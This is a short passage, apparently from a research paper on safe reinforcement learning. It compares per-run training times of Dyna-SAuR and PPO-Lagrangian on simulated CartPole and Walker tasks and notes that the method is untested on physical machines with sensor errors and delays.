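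Training Dyna-SAuR took about 8 hours per run on one graphics processor for CartPole and 24 for Walker. PPO-Lagrangian took 3 and 26 hours, so learning a filter was not always slower overall. Both plants were simulators that Dyna-SAuR treated as unknown. The results therefore show that a learner can explore an unfamiliar plant with few failures, but the method has not yet been tested with the sensor errors and delays of a physical machine.
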